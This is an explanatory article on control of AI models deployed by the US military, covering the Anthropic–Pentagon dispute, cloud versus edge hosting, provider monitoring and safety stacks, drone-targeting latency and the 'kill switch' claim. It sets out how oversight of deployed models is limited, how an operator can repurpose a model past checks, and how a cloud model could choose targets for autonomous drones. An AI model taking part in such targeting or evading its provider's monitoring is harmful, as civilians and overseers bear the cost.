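# Who controls a cloud-hosted AI model once the military runs it on edge devices

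## What do "cloud", "edge" and "control" mean for an AI model?

AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train large language models, which take in text and produce text, and sell them to armed forces and many other customers, usually with limits on how customers may use them. The company that trains and supplies a model is its provider. Sometimes the provider runs the model on its own computers, and the customer sends requests over a network. In other cases, a copy runs on computers operated by the military or a contractor, and a small enough model can run in a vehicle, a soldier's kit or a drone. How much control the provider keeps in each case depends partly on law and partly on engineering, and its legal control may not match its technical control.

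Anthropic's terms for the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025, "the Pentagon" for short) forbade using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare". The federal appeals ruling *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) describes what that could mean with Claude: a system that "independently identifies and classifies an object as a military target", judges that the target fits the criteria for attack, and fires.

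The military nevertheless ran Claude on systems that Anthropic could not access. US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, used it in a campaign called Operation Epic Fury, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). Central Command reached the model through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the defence contractor Palantir. Anthropic's role in such deployments ended once it had supplied the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company could not read the prompts that users typed, and the court called its ban "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no log of its own to show whether American forces had used Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January 2026. An Anthropic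 executive asked Palantir afterwards whether they had, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*.

### What the customer receives

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They guide how the model turns an input into a response. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* says they "encode the system's knowledge". The weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

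Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. A computer converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with the model's weights through a long series of multiplications and additions. This produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The computer picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. All of this happens on the machine that holds the weights, and no step requires contacting the company that trained them. A model like Claude also doesn't learn during inference, so the weights stay as delivered until somebody replaces them.

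Some providers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. The OECD treats openness as a spectrum, since a company may publish the code that runs a model but keep the weights private, or share the weights only under a restrictive licence. The public cannot access a copy on a classified network, but unless the provider has built a technical lock into the delivery, the military holding that copy is in much the same technical position as a hobbyist who has downloaded an open-weight model.

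Providers put restrictions in three places, and the location affects whether a restriction still applies when the model moves. One place is the weights, since training can make a model refuse certain tasks. The D.C. Circuit gives the example of Claude's refusal to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. This kind of restriction moves with the weights.

The safety stack is the software around the model that screens, records or blocks requests and outputs. It relies largely on classifiers, which are smaller models that label a request or an output as allowed or forbidden. Because the stack is separate from the model's weights, whoever runs the servers decides whether to use it and who can read its records. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security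 customers, has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see those scores and that the monitor cannot block anything.

The usage policy is the contractual list of things a customer may not do with the model. By January 2026, the military version of Anthropic's policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed uses such as analyzing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon instead wanted a term permitting "all lawful uses".

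### From the provider's servers to the drone

The Pentagon uses "cloud" more broadly than everyday speech, where the word means distant computers that belong to a technology company. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the Defense Information Systems Agency's (DISA's) rulebook for companies that want to host military data, defines cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources. One organisation has to offer the service to another, so an office that assembles dedicated hardware for its own use does not have a cloud. The machines can be any distance away, and the rules apply whoever owns or operates them. DISA lists government-owned clouds at the "tactical edge", meaning in the field.

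Here, a hosted model is any model that runs on servers and answers over a network, whoever operates those servers. An edge device is a computer in the field that can run software without a distant data centre. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) gives aircraft and drones as examples of edge systems. Four arrangements lie between running a model on the provider's premises and running it on a drone.

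The location nearest the provider is its own servers, or servers that it rents and administers. The weights stay there, and users send prompts and receive answers over the network. Every request therefore passes through machines where the provider can keep logs, run classifiers, change the model version, or close an account.

A classified cloud, run by a contractor or the military, is further out. Azure Government Secret is one example. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, cleared US citizens operate it from three regions over 500 miles apart, and it connects directly to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret data. Other systems are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Claude entered classified systems in late 2024, when Anthropic made it available on a Palantir platform for data up to the secret level.

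Several companies may share the work in a classified cloud. DISA describes a case in which one firm's software runs on a second firm's infrastructure in a third firm's data centre, and the model running there can come from yet another company. Knowing that a model is "in the cloud" is therefore little help in working out which of them can read its logs or shut it down. The model's provider may hand it over and have no further role, or it may stay involved. OpenAI says that under its agreement with the Pentagon it runs its own safety stack and has security-cleared staff involved.

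The Pentagon sorts cloud services by Impact Level, according to how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss would do. DISA assigns controlled but unclassified information to Level 4, unclassified information that needs stronger protection (including that of national security systems) to Level 5, and classified information up to secret to Level 6. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, and DISA's guide does not cover it. These levels don't determine who controls a model. Level 6 services must run on infrastructure separate from the provider's other customers, but DISA expects them to be exact or close copies of the commercial service. The provider could therefore see an office worker's use of the software but not a soldier's use of a nearly identical version.

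"Cloud" and "edge" start to overlap in a portable server. This is a rugged computer, in a command vehicle or on a ship, that holds a full copy of the model's weights and answers requests from nearby tablets and radios. The devices may reach it over a mesh network, in which each node relays data for the others so that the network survives the loss of some links. To the person with the tablet, it works like any other hosted model. But the server can keep running without an outside connection, and it may be a few metres from the fighting. It can still count as a cloud under DISA's definition.

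In the last arrangement, the weights are stored in the drone's memory and an onboard chip runs the model, so jamming the radio does not interrupt inference. Requests never leave the aircraft, so a remote safety stack cannot screen them. Any filter has to be on board too, where the drone's owner can remove it.

The military can use several of these arrangements at once. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) notes that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ from one Pentagon workspace to the next. A statement about what a provider can do with "its model" therefore needs to specify which copy.

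### Five powers

"Control" here covers the following five powers. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can have all of them, and it can lose them separately as the model moves from the cloud to edge devices.

1. To hold the only copy of the weights. A provider in this position decides whether the model runs anywhere else at all. Once a second copy exists, the provider relies on whoever has it to guard it and, some day, to delete it.
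2. To see the use. This may mean reading prompts and outputs, or only the records of a classifier. Remote attestation offers something narrower still: the hardware sends a distant party a cryptographic report of what software it is running. Such a report can identify the program without revealing what anyone asks it to do.
3. To stop the use, by cutting off one customer or shutting the model down. Declining to sell the next version is a much weaker thing, since the old one keeps running.
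4. To change the model's behaviour. Before delivery the provider does this through training. Afterwards it needs someone to install a new version or adjust the safety stack, and on a classified network that someone works for the military or a contractor.
5. To set binding terms, in a contract that gives the provider a legal remedy if the customer breaks it.

Holding the only copy of a model's weights makes it easier for a provider to see how the model is used, stop it and change it, but does not guarantee those powers. For example, a provider could keep the weights on its own servers and still promise a customer not to look at the prompts. The power to set terms is different because it does not require a connection to the model. A contract can bind the owner of a drone on the other side of the world as firmly as the user of a website, but it gives the provider no way to detect a breach.

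These powers are already separate in ordinary business software, as Microsoft's dealings with Israel's Ministry of Defense show. Microsoft sold the ministry software, cloud services and AI services, all subject to its terms of service "like all our customers", according to a company statement in Capacity's *Microsoft confirms supplying AI to Israel*. But Microsoft acknowledged in its *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers or other devices, and said this is typical of software installed on the customer's premises. It also could not see into the ministry's government cloud, because other companies supplied it.

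Later in 2025 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud for surveillance of Palestinians. eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report* recounts that Microsoft opened a review and then disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including its use of specific cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft could do this because those services ran on its own machines. Closing a subscription does not stop a program already installed on a server that never contacts Microsoft, even if the terms of service forbid the same conduct there. Even in its own cloud, Microsoft began its review in response to a newspaper article, so a company that can switch off a service may not know it has a reason to.

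### The dispute of 2026

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a supply chain risk designation against the company, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from certain systems on security grounds. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which covered only the cloud and excluded edge devices. By mid-September, Vincent reported, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other providers. Two federal courts, ruling a month apart under different statutes, had reached opposite decisions.

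Much of the dispute was about which powers Anthropic had. Anthropic insisted on the power to set terms. The Pentagon memorandum that justified the designation warned that the company might also "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

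## Does keeping a model in the cloud keep it out of weapons?

Anthropic tried to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons with a prohibition in its usage policy. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term and instead assured the public that its models would stay out of such weapons largely because they would stay in the cloud.

### OpenAI's argument

Before OpenAI had a deal, its chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo proposing a contract that covered every use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). His examples of the exceptions were domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. Data centres are well suited to analysing surveillance data, so he must have thought the cloud would exclude the weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman then told a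 staff meeting that OpenAI would decide which models to deploy and where, and would keep them off edge systems. He added that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

The company made its full case on 28 February, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The part about location comes down to two premises:

1. Under the agreement, OpenAI's models run only in the cloud and never on edge devices.
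2. A fully autonomous weapon would need the model to run on an edge device.

OpenAI says its cloud arrangement with the Pentagon "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". This argument assumes that the models stay in the cloud and that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model running on the device. OpenAI can do a lot to ensure the first, since it can decline to hand over a copy for use on a drone. The second depends on how weapons work, which a contract can't change.

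The post doesn't defend the second premise, but there is a decent case for it. A weapon that needs no human supervision is most valuable where the enemy is jamming radio signals, because a human pilot would lose contact with the aircraft there. A model in a distant data centre would lose contact too. If the link is good enough for the model, it is probably good enough for a person to watch the video and approve the strike, so the military has less reason to leave the person out. Delay is also a problem for a cloud model, since a drone closing on a moving vehicle has to correct its course many times a second.

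OpenAI relies on more than the model's location. It says it runs its own safety stack with full discretion over it. It also says it can update the classifiers and use them to check independently that nobody has crossed its red lines. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract. Together, these measures would give OpenAI far more oversight than Anthropic had, since Anthropic could not read what users typed into Claude on classified systems. In a public question-and-answer session on X, excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*, Altman wrote that if he had to pick one, he would "rather rely on technical safeguards" than on documents.

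Keeping the model in the cloud is supposed to make one kind of weapon impossible, and it also lets OpenAI watch for other misuse. That monitoring could still matter if cloud hosting turned out not to prevent that kind of weapon.

### Have the terms changed?

OpenAI announced one set of changes, on 2 March 2026. They tightened the language on surveillance of Americans and stated that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement, but left the cloud-only term unchanged. On 1 May the Pentagon signed another round of agreements for its classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). OpenAI still described the deployment as cloud-only on its website in mid-August.

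In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement prohibits using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). His statement listed forbidden uses and did not mention the cloud.

It is harder to tell what enforces the cloud-only term. The contract passages that OpenAI published cover permitted uses, not where the model runs. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained an amendment dated 27 February, but the government had blacked out its entire "System Oversight" section. Even if the model stays in the cloud, an unredacted clause allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the regional headquarters that run American military operations.

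The published passages also don't define "cloud" or "edge device", so a portable server in a command vehicle might satisfy the cloud-only term, because DISA could class it as a cloud.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that, in a contract version disclosed through the same lawsuit, the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI is right, the document shows only what the Pentagon wanted. But the other safeguards, including cloud hosting, would matter more if the model rarely refused.

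### The offer Anthropic turned down

Anthropic had considered a very similar arrangement and rejected it, according to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*. The account, which is flattering to Anthropic, comes from one unnamed source "familiar with the negotiations". The Pentagon did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, and Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to an earlier company statement.

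The source said somebody suggested getting around the impasse over autonomous weapons by having the Pentagon promise to keep Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves. The account does not specify which side suggested this. Under that arrangement, Claude might pull together intelligence before an operation, but it would not decide to kill, and any deadly mistake by a drone would not be Claude's.

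Anthropic answered that the boundary between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient". Mesh networks that include cloud data centres can now coordinate drones on the battlefield. Engineers design the drones to keep working without a connection, but the military will want to keep them connected to the most powerful models for as long as it can, because a better connection makes a drone more capable.

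The Ukrainian news site Hvylya relays more of the source's reasoning, which was that if the model was making battlefield decisions, having it on an Amazon server in Virginia and not in a war zone was "a distinction without much difference". Anthropic apparently reached that view with little analysis. Hours after Anthropic's deal collapsed, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon under which its models would be available only through the cloud.

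Going by The Atlantic's account, Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon failed over surveillance, not over Anthropic's refusal of a cloud compromise. The Pentagon made a major concession on the last day, agreeing to drop phrases such as "as appropriate" that had weakened its promises on both surveillance and weapons. But it still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans, such as their search histories and movements.

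Anthropic also did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. According to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, its concern was reliability. It thought combat drones might one day be more precise than human operators, but that today's models were not good enough and that using them too early could kill civilians or friendly troops. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make such systems more reliable. Keeping the model in the cloud does little to address this concern, because a model that mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle will make the same mistake whether it runs in a data centre or on a drone.

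The gradient argument contains an ethical claim, that a battlefield decision is equally serious wherever the computer is, and an engineering claim, that a model in a data centre can take part in such decisions. Anyone can check the engineering claim against how the networks work, without having to trust The Atlantic's source.

### How a data centre reaches a drone

Suppose a group of drones is searching for vehicles, and a large model in a data centre is coordinating them. A sighting travels up to the model and an order comes back down roughly like this:

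1. A camera on one drone films the ground. Live video from every aircraft would swamp the network, so a small program on board picks out likely vehicles and sends a short message: a position, a time, a label and perhaps a cropped picture.
2. The drone's radio passes the message to a neighbour, which may be another drone, a truck or a soldier's radio. Each node keeps an up-to-date table of which neighbours lead towards which destinations, and forwards the message accordingly.
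3. After one or more of these hops, the message reaches a gateway, a node that also has a satellite terminal or a cable connection. The gateway sends it on to the data centre.
4. Software in the data centre combines it with other reports and puts a request to the model. The model's answer is text, such as a ranked list of targets or a list saying which drone should go where.
5. Another program turns the text into commands that the drones' autopilots accept. An officer may have to approve them first, but the network would carry them just as well if nobody did.
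6. The commands go back through the gateway and across the mesh, and the autopilot carries them out.

The large model is never on the drone in this sequence. The drone needs a camera, a radio, an autopilot and a small detection program, none of which has to come from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Jamming floods a radio frequency with noise so that receivers cannot pick out the signal. Its effect depends on which link it blocks. If it blocks the link between two drones, each stops getting acknowledgements from the other, drops that route from its table and sends its messages through other neighbours, so they arrive a little later. If it blocks the mesh's only gateway, the whole group loses its connection to the data centre. The drones can still exchange messages with one another, and a portable server in a nearby vehicle could take over the coordination if the military has put a model on it.

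A drone that has lost every link follows the instructions in its memory. Depending on how its makers programmed it, it might circle, fly home or carry on towards the last target it received. The third possibility is a problem for OpenAI's argument, because a model in the cloud could have picked the target before jamming cut the drone off, and the drone could still strike it.

Battlefield practice in Ukraine partly supports OpenAI here. Heavy jamming has led drone makers to put more software on the aircraft, including terminal guidance programs that keep the camera fixed on a target and steer the last few hundred metres after the pilot's signal has gone. Armies also have reason to avoid transmitting, since a radio signal can give away the sender's position. The Atlantic's source was therefore too confident in suggesting that the military will always want as much connection as possible. But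 the guidance programs only have to follow a target that the pilot has chosen over a radio link, and a model in a data centre could make that choice over the same link.

American procurement is moving in the direction Anthropic described. The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's main programme for buying commercial cloud services, is partly meant to move computing closer to the fighting. The programme also made Claude easy to host in data centres. Amazon provides the largest share of its services, and Defense One (2026) reported that Claude reached classified networks before its rivals partly because it was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's systems.

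The decisions involved in a drone strike differ in how long they can wait, and so in how far away the computer can be:

| Decision | Time usually available | Where the computer can be |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Days for a building, seconds or minutes for a vehicle | Distant data centre, portable server or drone |
| Assigning drones to targets | Seconds to minutes | Distant data centre, portable server or drone |
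| Planning a route | Seconds to minutes, but a fraction of a second to dodge an obstacle | Anywhere for the overall route, on the drone for dodging |
| Final steering | Hundredths or tenths of a second | On the drone, or very close with a fast and reliable link |

### What a second of delay rules out

A worked example shows why final steering is different. Take a small drone flying at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. It sends a request over a satellite link with a round trip of 0.6 seconds, and the model takes 0.5 seconds to generate a short answer. Before the order arrives, the drone has flown

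20 m/s × (0.6 s + 0.5 s) = 22 m.

If the round trip takes only 0.1 seconds, the distance is

20 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.5 s) = 12 m.

The numbers are illustrative but realistic. A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 km up. The request and the reply must each travel up to it and back down, a total of about 143,000 km. That takes a radio signal nearly half a second, not counting delays from equipment. Delays are much shorter over low-orbit satellites and ground cables.

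A better link cannot bring the distance below 10 m, because the drone flies that far while the model is generating its answer. Virginia is roughly 11,000 km from the Persian Gulf, and light in a fibre-optic cable would take about 0.11 seconds to go there and back along a direct route. Putting the data centre beside the battlefield would therefore shorten the distance by only a little over 2 m. The remark about the server in Virginia is sound on this narrow point.

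Twelve or 22 metres is far too much for the last moments of an attack. If a tree stands 15 m ahead, the drone with the slower link hits it before the order to turn arrives, and the drone with the faster link has 3 m left to turn. A camera taking 30 pictures a second takes 33 more during a 1.1-second exchange, so the model would be steering by an outdated view. The delay on real links also varies from moment to moment, which is worse for steering than a constant delay that engineers can allow for.

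But 22 m is not the distance by which the drone would miss. If the target is a building, the model can send its coordinates once and the autopilot can do the rest, so the delay makes no difference at all. If the target is a car moving at 15 m/s, it travels 16.5 m during the 1.1 seconds, but software can predict most of that from its speed and direction. The error comes from what the car does unexpectedly. Suppose it brakes hard as the request goes out, slowing by 5 metres per second every second. The prediction is then wrong by

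½ × 5 m/s² × (1.1 s)² ≈ 3 m,

or about 0.9 m with the faster link. An onboard tracker that follows the car in the camera image can correct an error of either size. It has to recognise the same car from one picture to the next, which is a far easier job than deciding whether the car is worth attacking.

Some models also reason at length before they answer. If that takes 30 seconds, the drone on the satellite link flies 612 m, and the car may travel 459 m. The model's choice of target could still be right, but the drones would have to find the car again. The delay hardly matters for fixed targets such as a bridge or an ammunition store.

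Missile defence is a useful test because it seems like a job that a remote computer couldn't do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks with Anthropic, told Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication, that defenders might have 90 seconds to detect, target and shoot a missile, too little for people to manage without automation. AI might separate the missile from decoys and decide which weapon to use. Michael said Anthropic was open to this example.

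About 80 consecutive exchanges of 1.1 seconds fit into ninety seconds, so the delay would not prevent a model in a data centre from choosing the weapon. It would be too long for guiding the interceptor at the end, because a missile moving at 5 km per second covers 5.5 km during a single exchange. It is doubtful, however, that a language model is the right tool for sorting missiles from decoys, and Michael spoke only of "AI".

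A distant model therefore responds too slowly to do the final steering, dodge obstacles or handle any target that appears and vanishes within a second or two. But it is fast enough to choose most targets, assign drones to them and plan the approach.

### Who chooses the target

OpenAI's second premise is that a fully autonomous weapon would require edge deployment. That is true if it means that some software must run on the drone. But OpenAI's conclusion follows only if its own model must run there, and it doesn't have to, because other software on the drone could do the steering while OpenAI's model chooses the target from the cloud.

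A model can stay in the cloud and still be part of an autonomous weapon. For example, OpenAI's model could read reports from 50 drones, pick out the vehicles that look like air-defence launchers and assign a drone to each, while another company's tracker steers each drone to its target. If no person approves anything after the operation begins, the system as a whole finds, judges and attacks its targets, even though OpenAI's model has stayed in the cloud as the agreement requires. Such a system would fit both the D.C. Circuit's description of lethal autonomous warfare and the definition in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that OpenAI's contract cites, because neither depends on where the computer is. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

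OpenAI could reply that no sensible military would build such a thing, because the whole group would be useless once the enemy jammed the gateway. This is a fair point if the enemy has strong jamming, but a weaker one if it doesn't, or if the drones need the data centre only for a minute at the start. The related argument, that a link good enough for a model is good enough for a person, gets weaker as the number of drones grows. Fifty drones may share one satellite link, but watching 50 video feeds takes a lot of people, and a shortage of people is a reason to automate even without jamming.

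A better reply is that OpenAI's other safeguards would catch the arrangement. Its published contract language places restrictions on using its models to direct autonomous weapons, and requests for target lists would pass through a safety stack that OpenAI runs. This is a real advantage of the cloud, but it gives OpenAI only a chance to notice such a weapon, whereas OpenAI claimed that the cloud makes one impossible. Whether OpenAI notices depends on how much the requests reveal. A request to rank 40 vehicles by military importance can look the same whether the answer goes to an officer's screen or straight to the program that commands the drones.

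The word "direct" is less clear. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years until June 2025, writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that OpenAI's promise not to "direct" autonomous weapons "requires further clarification", particularly because the company had worked on a Pentagon drone-swarm trial. According to The Decoder, she is concerned that OpenAI might accept its models as part of an autonomous weapon as long as they did not make the final decision. In the example of the 50 drones, it isn't obvious which decision is final. The model chose the vehicle, but the tracker, which only kept the vehicle in view, was the last program to act.

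The US military already uses cloud-hosted models in work close to the choice of target. Anthropic (2026) listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military uses of Claude. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command's uses of Claude in the campaign against Iran included "target identification". These uses did not require running Claude on an aircraft. Bloomberg News later asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know. The reports show that a model hosted far from a weapon can still play a part in deciding what it hits, though they do not show that anything fired without a person's approval.

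There is less evidence about weapons that do act alone. In a post soon after the dispute, the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argued that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. It also said that AI systems in Ukraine were already detecting and striking targets, sometimes without meaningful human oversight, and engaging three to four times as many as before. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless "fully" is defined very strictly. The Intercept recounts that by late August the New York Times had described fully autonomous drones in use, guided by machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. If the chips were on the aircraft, which seems likely, the case supports OpenAI to some degree, because the builders of a working autonomous weapon put its software on board. It doesn't show that all of the software had to be there, or that a large language model was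 involved.

A rule that keeps a model in the cloud does not prevent it from effectively choosing targets, even when a person must approve each one. The Internet Governance Project warns of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's judgement, and expects it to get worse when the rules on AI use are loose. An officer who has to approve 40 targets in ten minutes has 15 seconds for each. If the officer accepts nearly all of them, the model has in practice chosen the targets, although the weapon is not autonomous on paper.

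Keeping the model in the cloud imposes some useful limits, but they fall well short of keeping it out of the weapon's decisions. A cloud-only model cannot steer the drone through its last seconds or choose a new target for a drone that has lost contact. A person who wanted to stop the attack could at least prevent further orders by cutting the link, and someone who captured the drone would not find the model's weights in its memory. These limits are especially useful to a company worried about an unreliable model improvising without supervision.

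They also depend on the cloud staying where it is, and armies at war have reasons to move it. Iran sent drones to attack Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets*, and Amazon had to work to restore service. A commander who relies on a large model will not want to lose it to a strike on a building in another country or to a jammed satellite link. The obvious remedy is to keep another copy on military-run servers closer to the troops.

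## What can a provider still do to a model installed on military-run servers?

Anthropic had supplied a copy of this kind well before its dispute with the Pentagon. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, on platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners, such as Palantir. An unusual amount of detail about this arrangement is public because Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply chain risk, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in its August 2026 order.

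Nearly all the technical detail comes from Anthropic, mainly from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the case on the written record, accepted his account because the government did not dispute it. The government was in a good position to dispute it, since the Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems, and proof that Anthropic could get into them would have greatly helped the government's case. Government lawyers even relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in one of their own arguments.

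### The five powers under Claude Gov

Anthropic lost sole possession of the weights when it delivered the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. An officer might still have been unable to copy the files, since a cloud company can let customers send requests to a model without giving them access to its weights. But after delivery, Anthropic could control who used that copy and how many servers ran it only through a contract.

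Anthropic also could not see how the model was being used, because it had no access to the prompts or the monitor's risk scores. Sharing the scores could have been a useful compromise. A weekly count of high-risk prompts, for example, would have shown Anthropic that something had changed without revealing what anyone had typed.

Anthropic also could not stop the use, because the monitor could only record scores and the company had no other way to interrupt the service. Anthropic can close a commercial customer's account itself. With Claude Gov, it could end its contract with a partner, but someone else would have to turn the model off.

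Anthropic could no longer change the model's behaviour on its own. It could train a new version and offer it to the Pentagon, which decided when, or whether, to install it.

After delivery, Anthropic kept only the power to set terms of use. Its partners agreed to its usage policy, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Claude's training might still make it refuse some requests, but Anthropic had to settle those refusals before delivery. It could not make an installed copy stricter if it later learned of uses it disliked.

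Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, argued that the company wanted more than this. He wrote that it had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy.

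Even by Michael's account, the approval would have come by telephone, and no lock on the server would have stopped an officer who ignored the contract. Waiting for approval might take time that a missile attack does not allow, which is a serious objection to such a contract term.

### Why an installed model stays the same

Running an installed model does not change its weights. A chatbot can seem to learn during a conversation, but only because the software resends the earlier messages to the model with each new one. Once the software stops sending them, the model retains nothing from them.

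An operator can check that nobody has altered the weights by using a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. For a 200-gigabyte model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each, the common SHA-256 method produces a fingerprint of only 64 characters, yet changing a single weight would produce a completely different one. The operator can record the fingerprint on the day of approval and compute it again every night, and if the two match, the files are the ones that passed the tests.

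Michael's memorandum of 2 March 2026, which the Pentagon used to justify the designation, described a risk of "drift", in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. Anthropic could not introduce data into the installed copy. A static model can still get worse at its work, usually because conditions change after it is trained. If an enemy starts using a new kind of decoy, a model trained on older reports may misread it, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The remedy is often a newer model, so excluding the provider makes this kind of drift harder to fix.

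A fault in a language model is harder to correct than one in conventional software. If a mapping program puts a bridge in the wrong place, a programmer can rewrite the few lines responsible and send out a patch that leaves the rest alone. A language model's tendency to, say, overrate the threat from pickup trucks comes from a great many weights that also affect its other answers. To correct it, Anthropic would have to train the model further, which could change unrelated behaviour. The court accepted that Claude cannot receive updates like ordinary software and that a new model must completely replace the old one.

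Whoever runs the server has quicker ways to change what the model does. An administrator can usually rewrite the standing instructions that accompany each request, connect the model to new data, or pass its answers to another program. None of this changes the weights, so the nightly fingerprint would still match. Yet a model that summarises reports for an analyst could instead be instructed to rank targets, with its answers sent to drone-control software. A matching fingerprint shows the operator that the provider has not altered the model, but the provider cannot tell from it how the model is being used.

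### Who approves a new version

Before a new version of Claude can be used in operations, the cloud companies and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work, including the Pentagon's intended uses, and compare its answers with a baseline for the model and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise this testing and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

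Ramasamy told the court that Anthropic could provide an update only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, which AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) identified as Amazon Web Services. Either could therefore refuse a version that Anthropic wanted to install.

Such tests should be good at catching a general decline. If testers ask the old and new versions to summarise the same 1,000 intelligence reports, and the number of summaries with serious errors rises from 30 to 80, they have a clear reason to keep the old version. A fault that appears only in rare circumstances is harder to find, because the testers have to think of those circumstances first.

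The approval process protects the Pentagon from sabotage by its supplier, but it also slows emergency repairs. If Anthropic learned during a war that one version of Claude often confused hospitals with barracks, it could withdraw that version from its commercial service the same day. On the military's servers, the faulty version would keep running until the Pentagon turned it off or approved a replacement. If the fault appeared mainly in military work, Anthropic might also be slow to learn of it, since it could not see the prompts.

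### What became of the "kill switch" claim

Michael's four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale for the designation. He wrote that the Pentagon would have to "operate a black box controlled by a hostile party". He warned that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during an operation if the company felt the military had crossed its red lines. The Pentagon's record, including the memorandum, did not explain how Anthropic could do this.

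On 17 March Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. AI News reported on 20 March that Ramasamy had denied the company had any "back door or remote 'kill switch'". He wrote that Anthropic staff could not log into a Pentagon system to disable the model because "the technology simply does not function that way". On 24 March Michael filed another declaration, which left out the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only the risk from model updates.

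Anthropic repeated its denial in its parallel case before the federal appeals court in Washington. It argued that it had no visibility into a deployed model and no technical ability to control it, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

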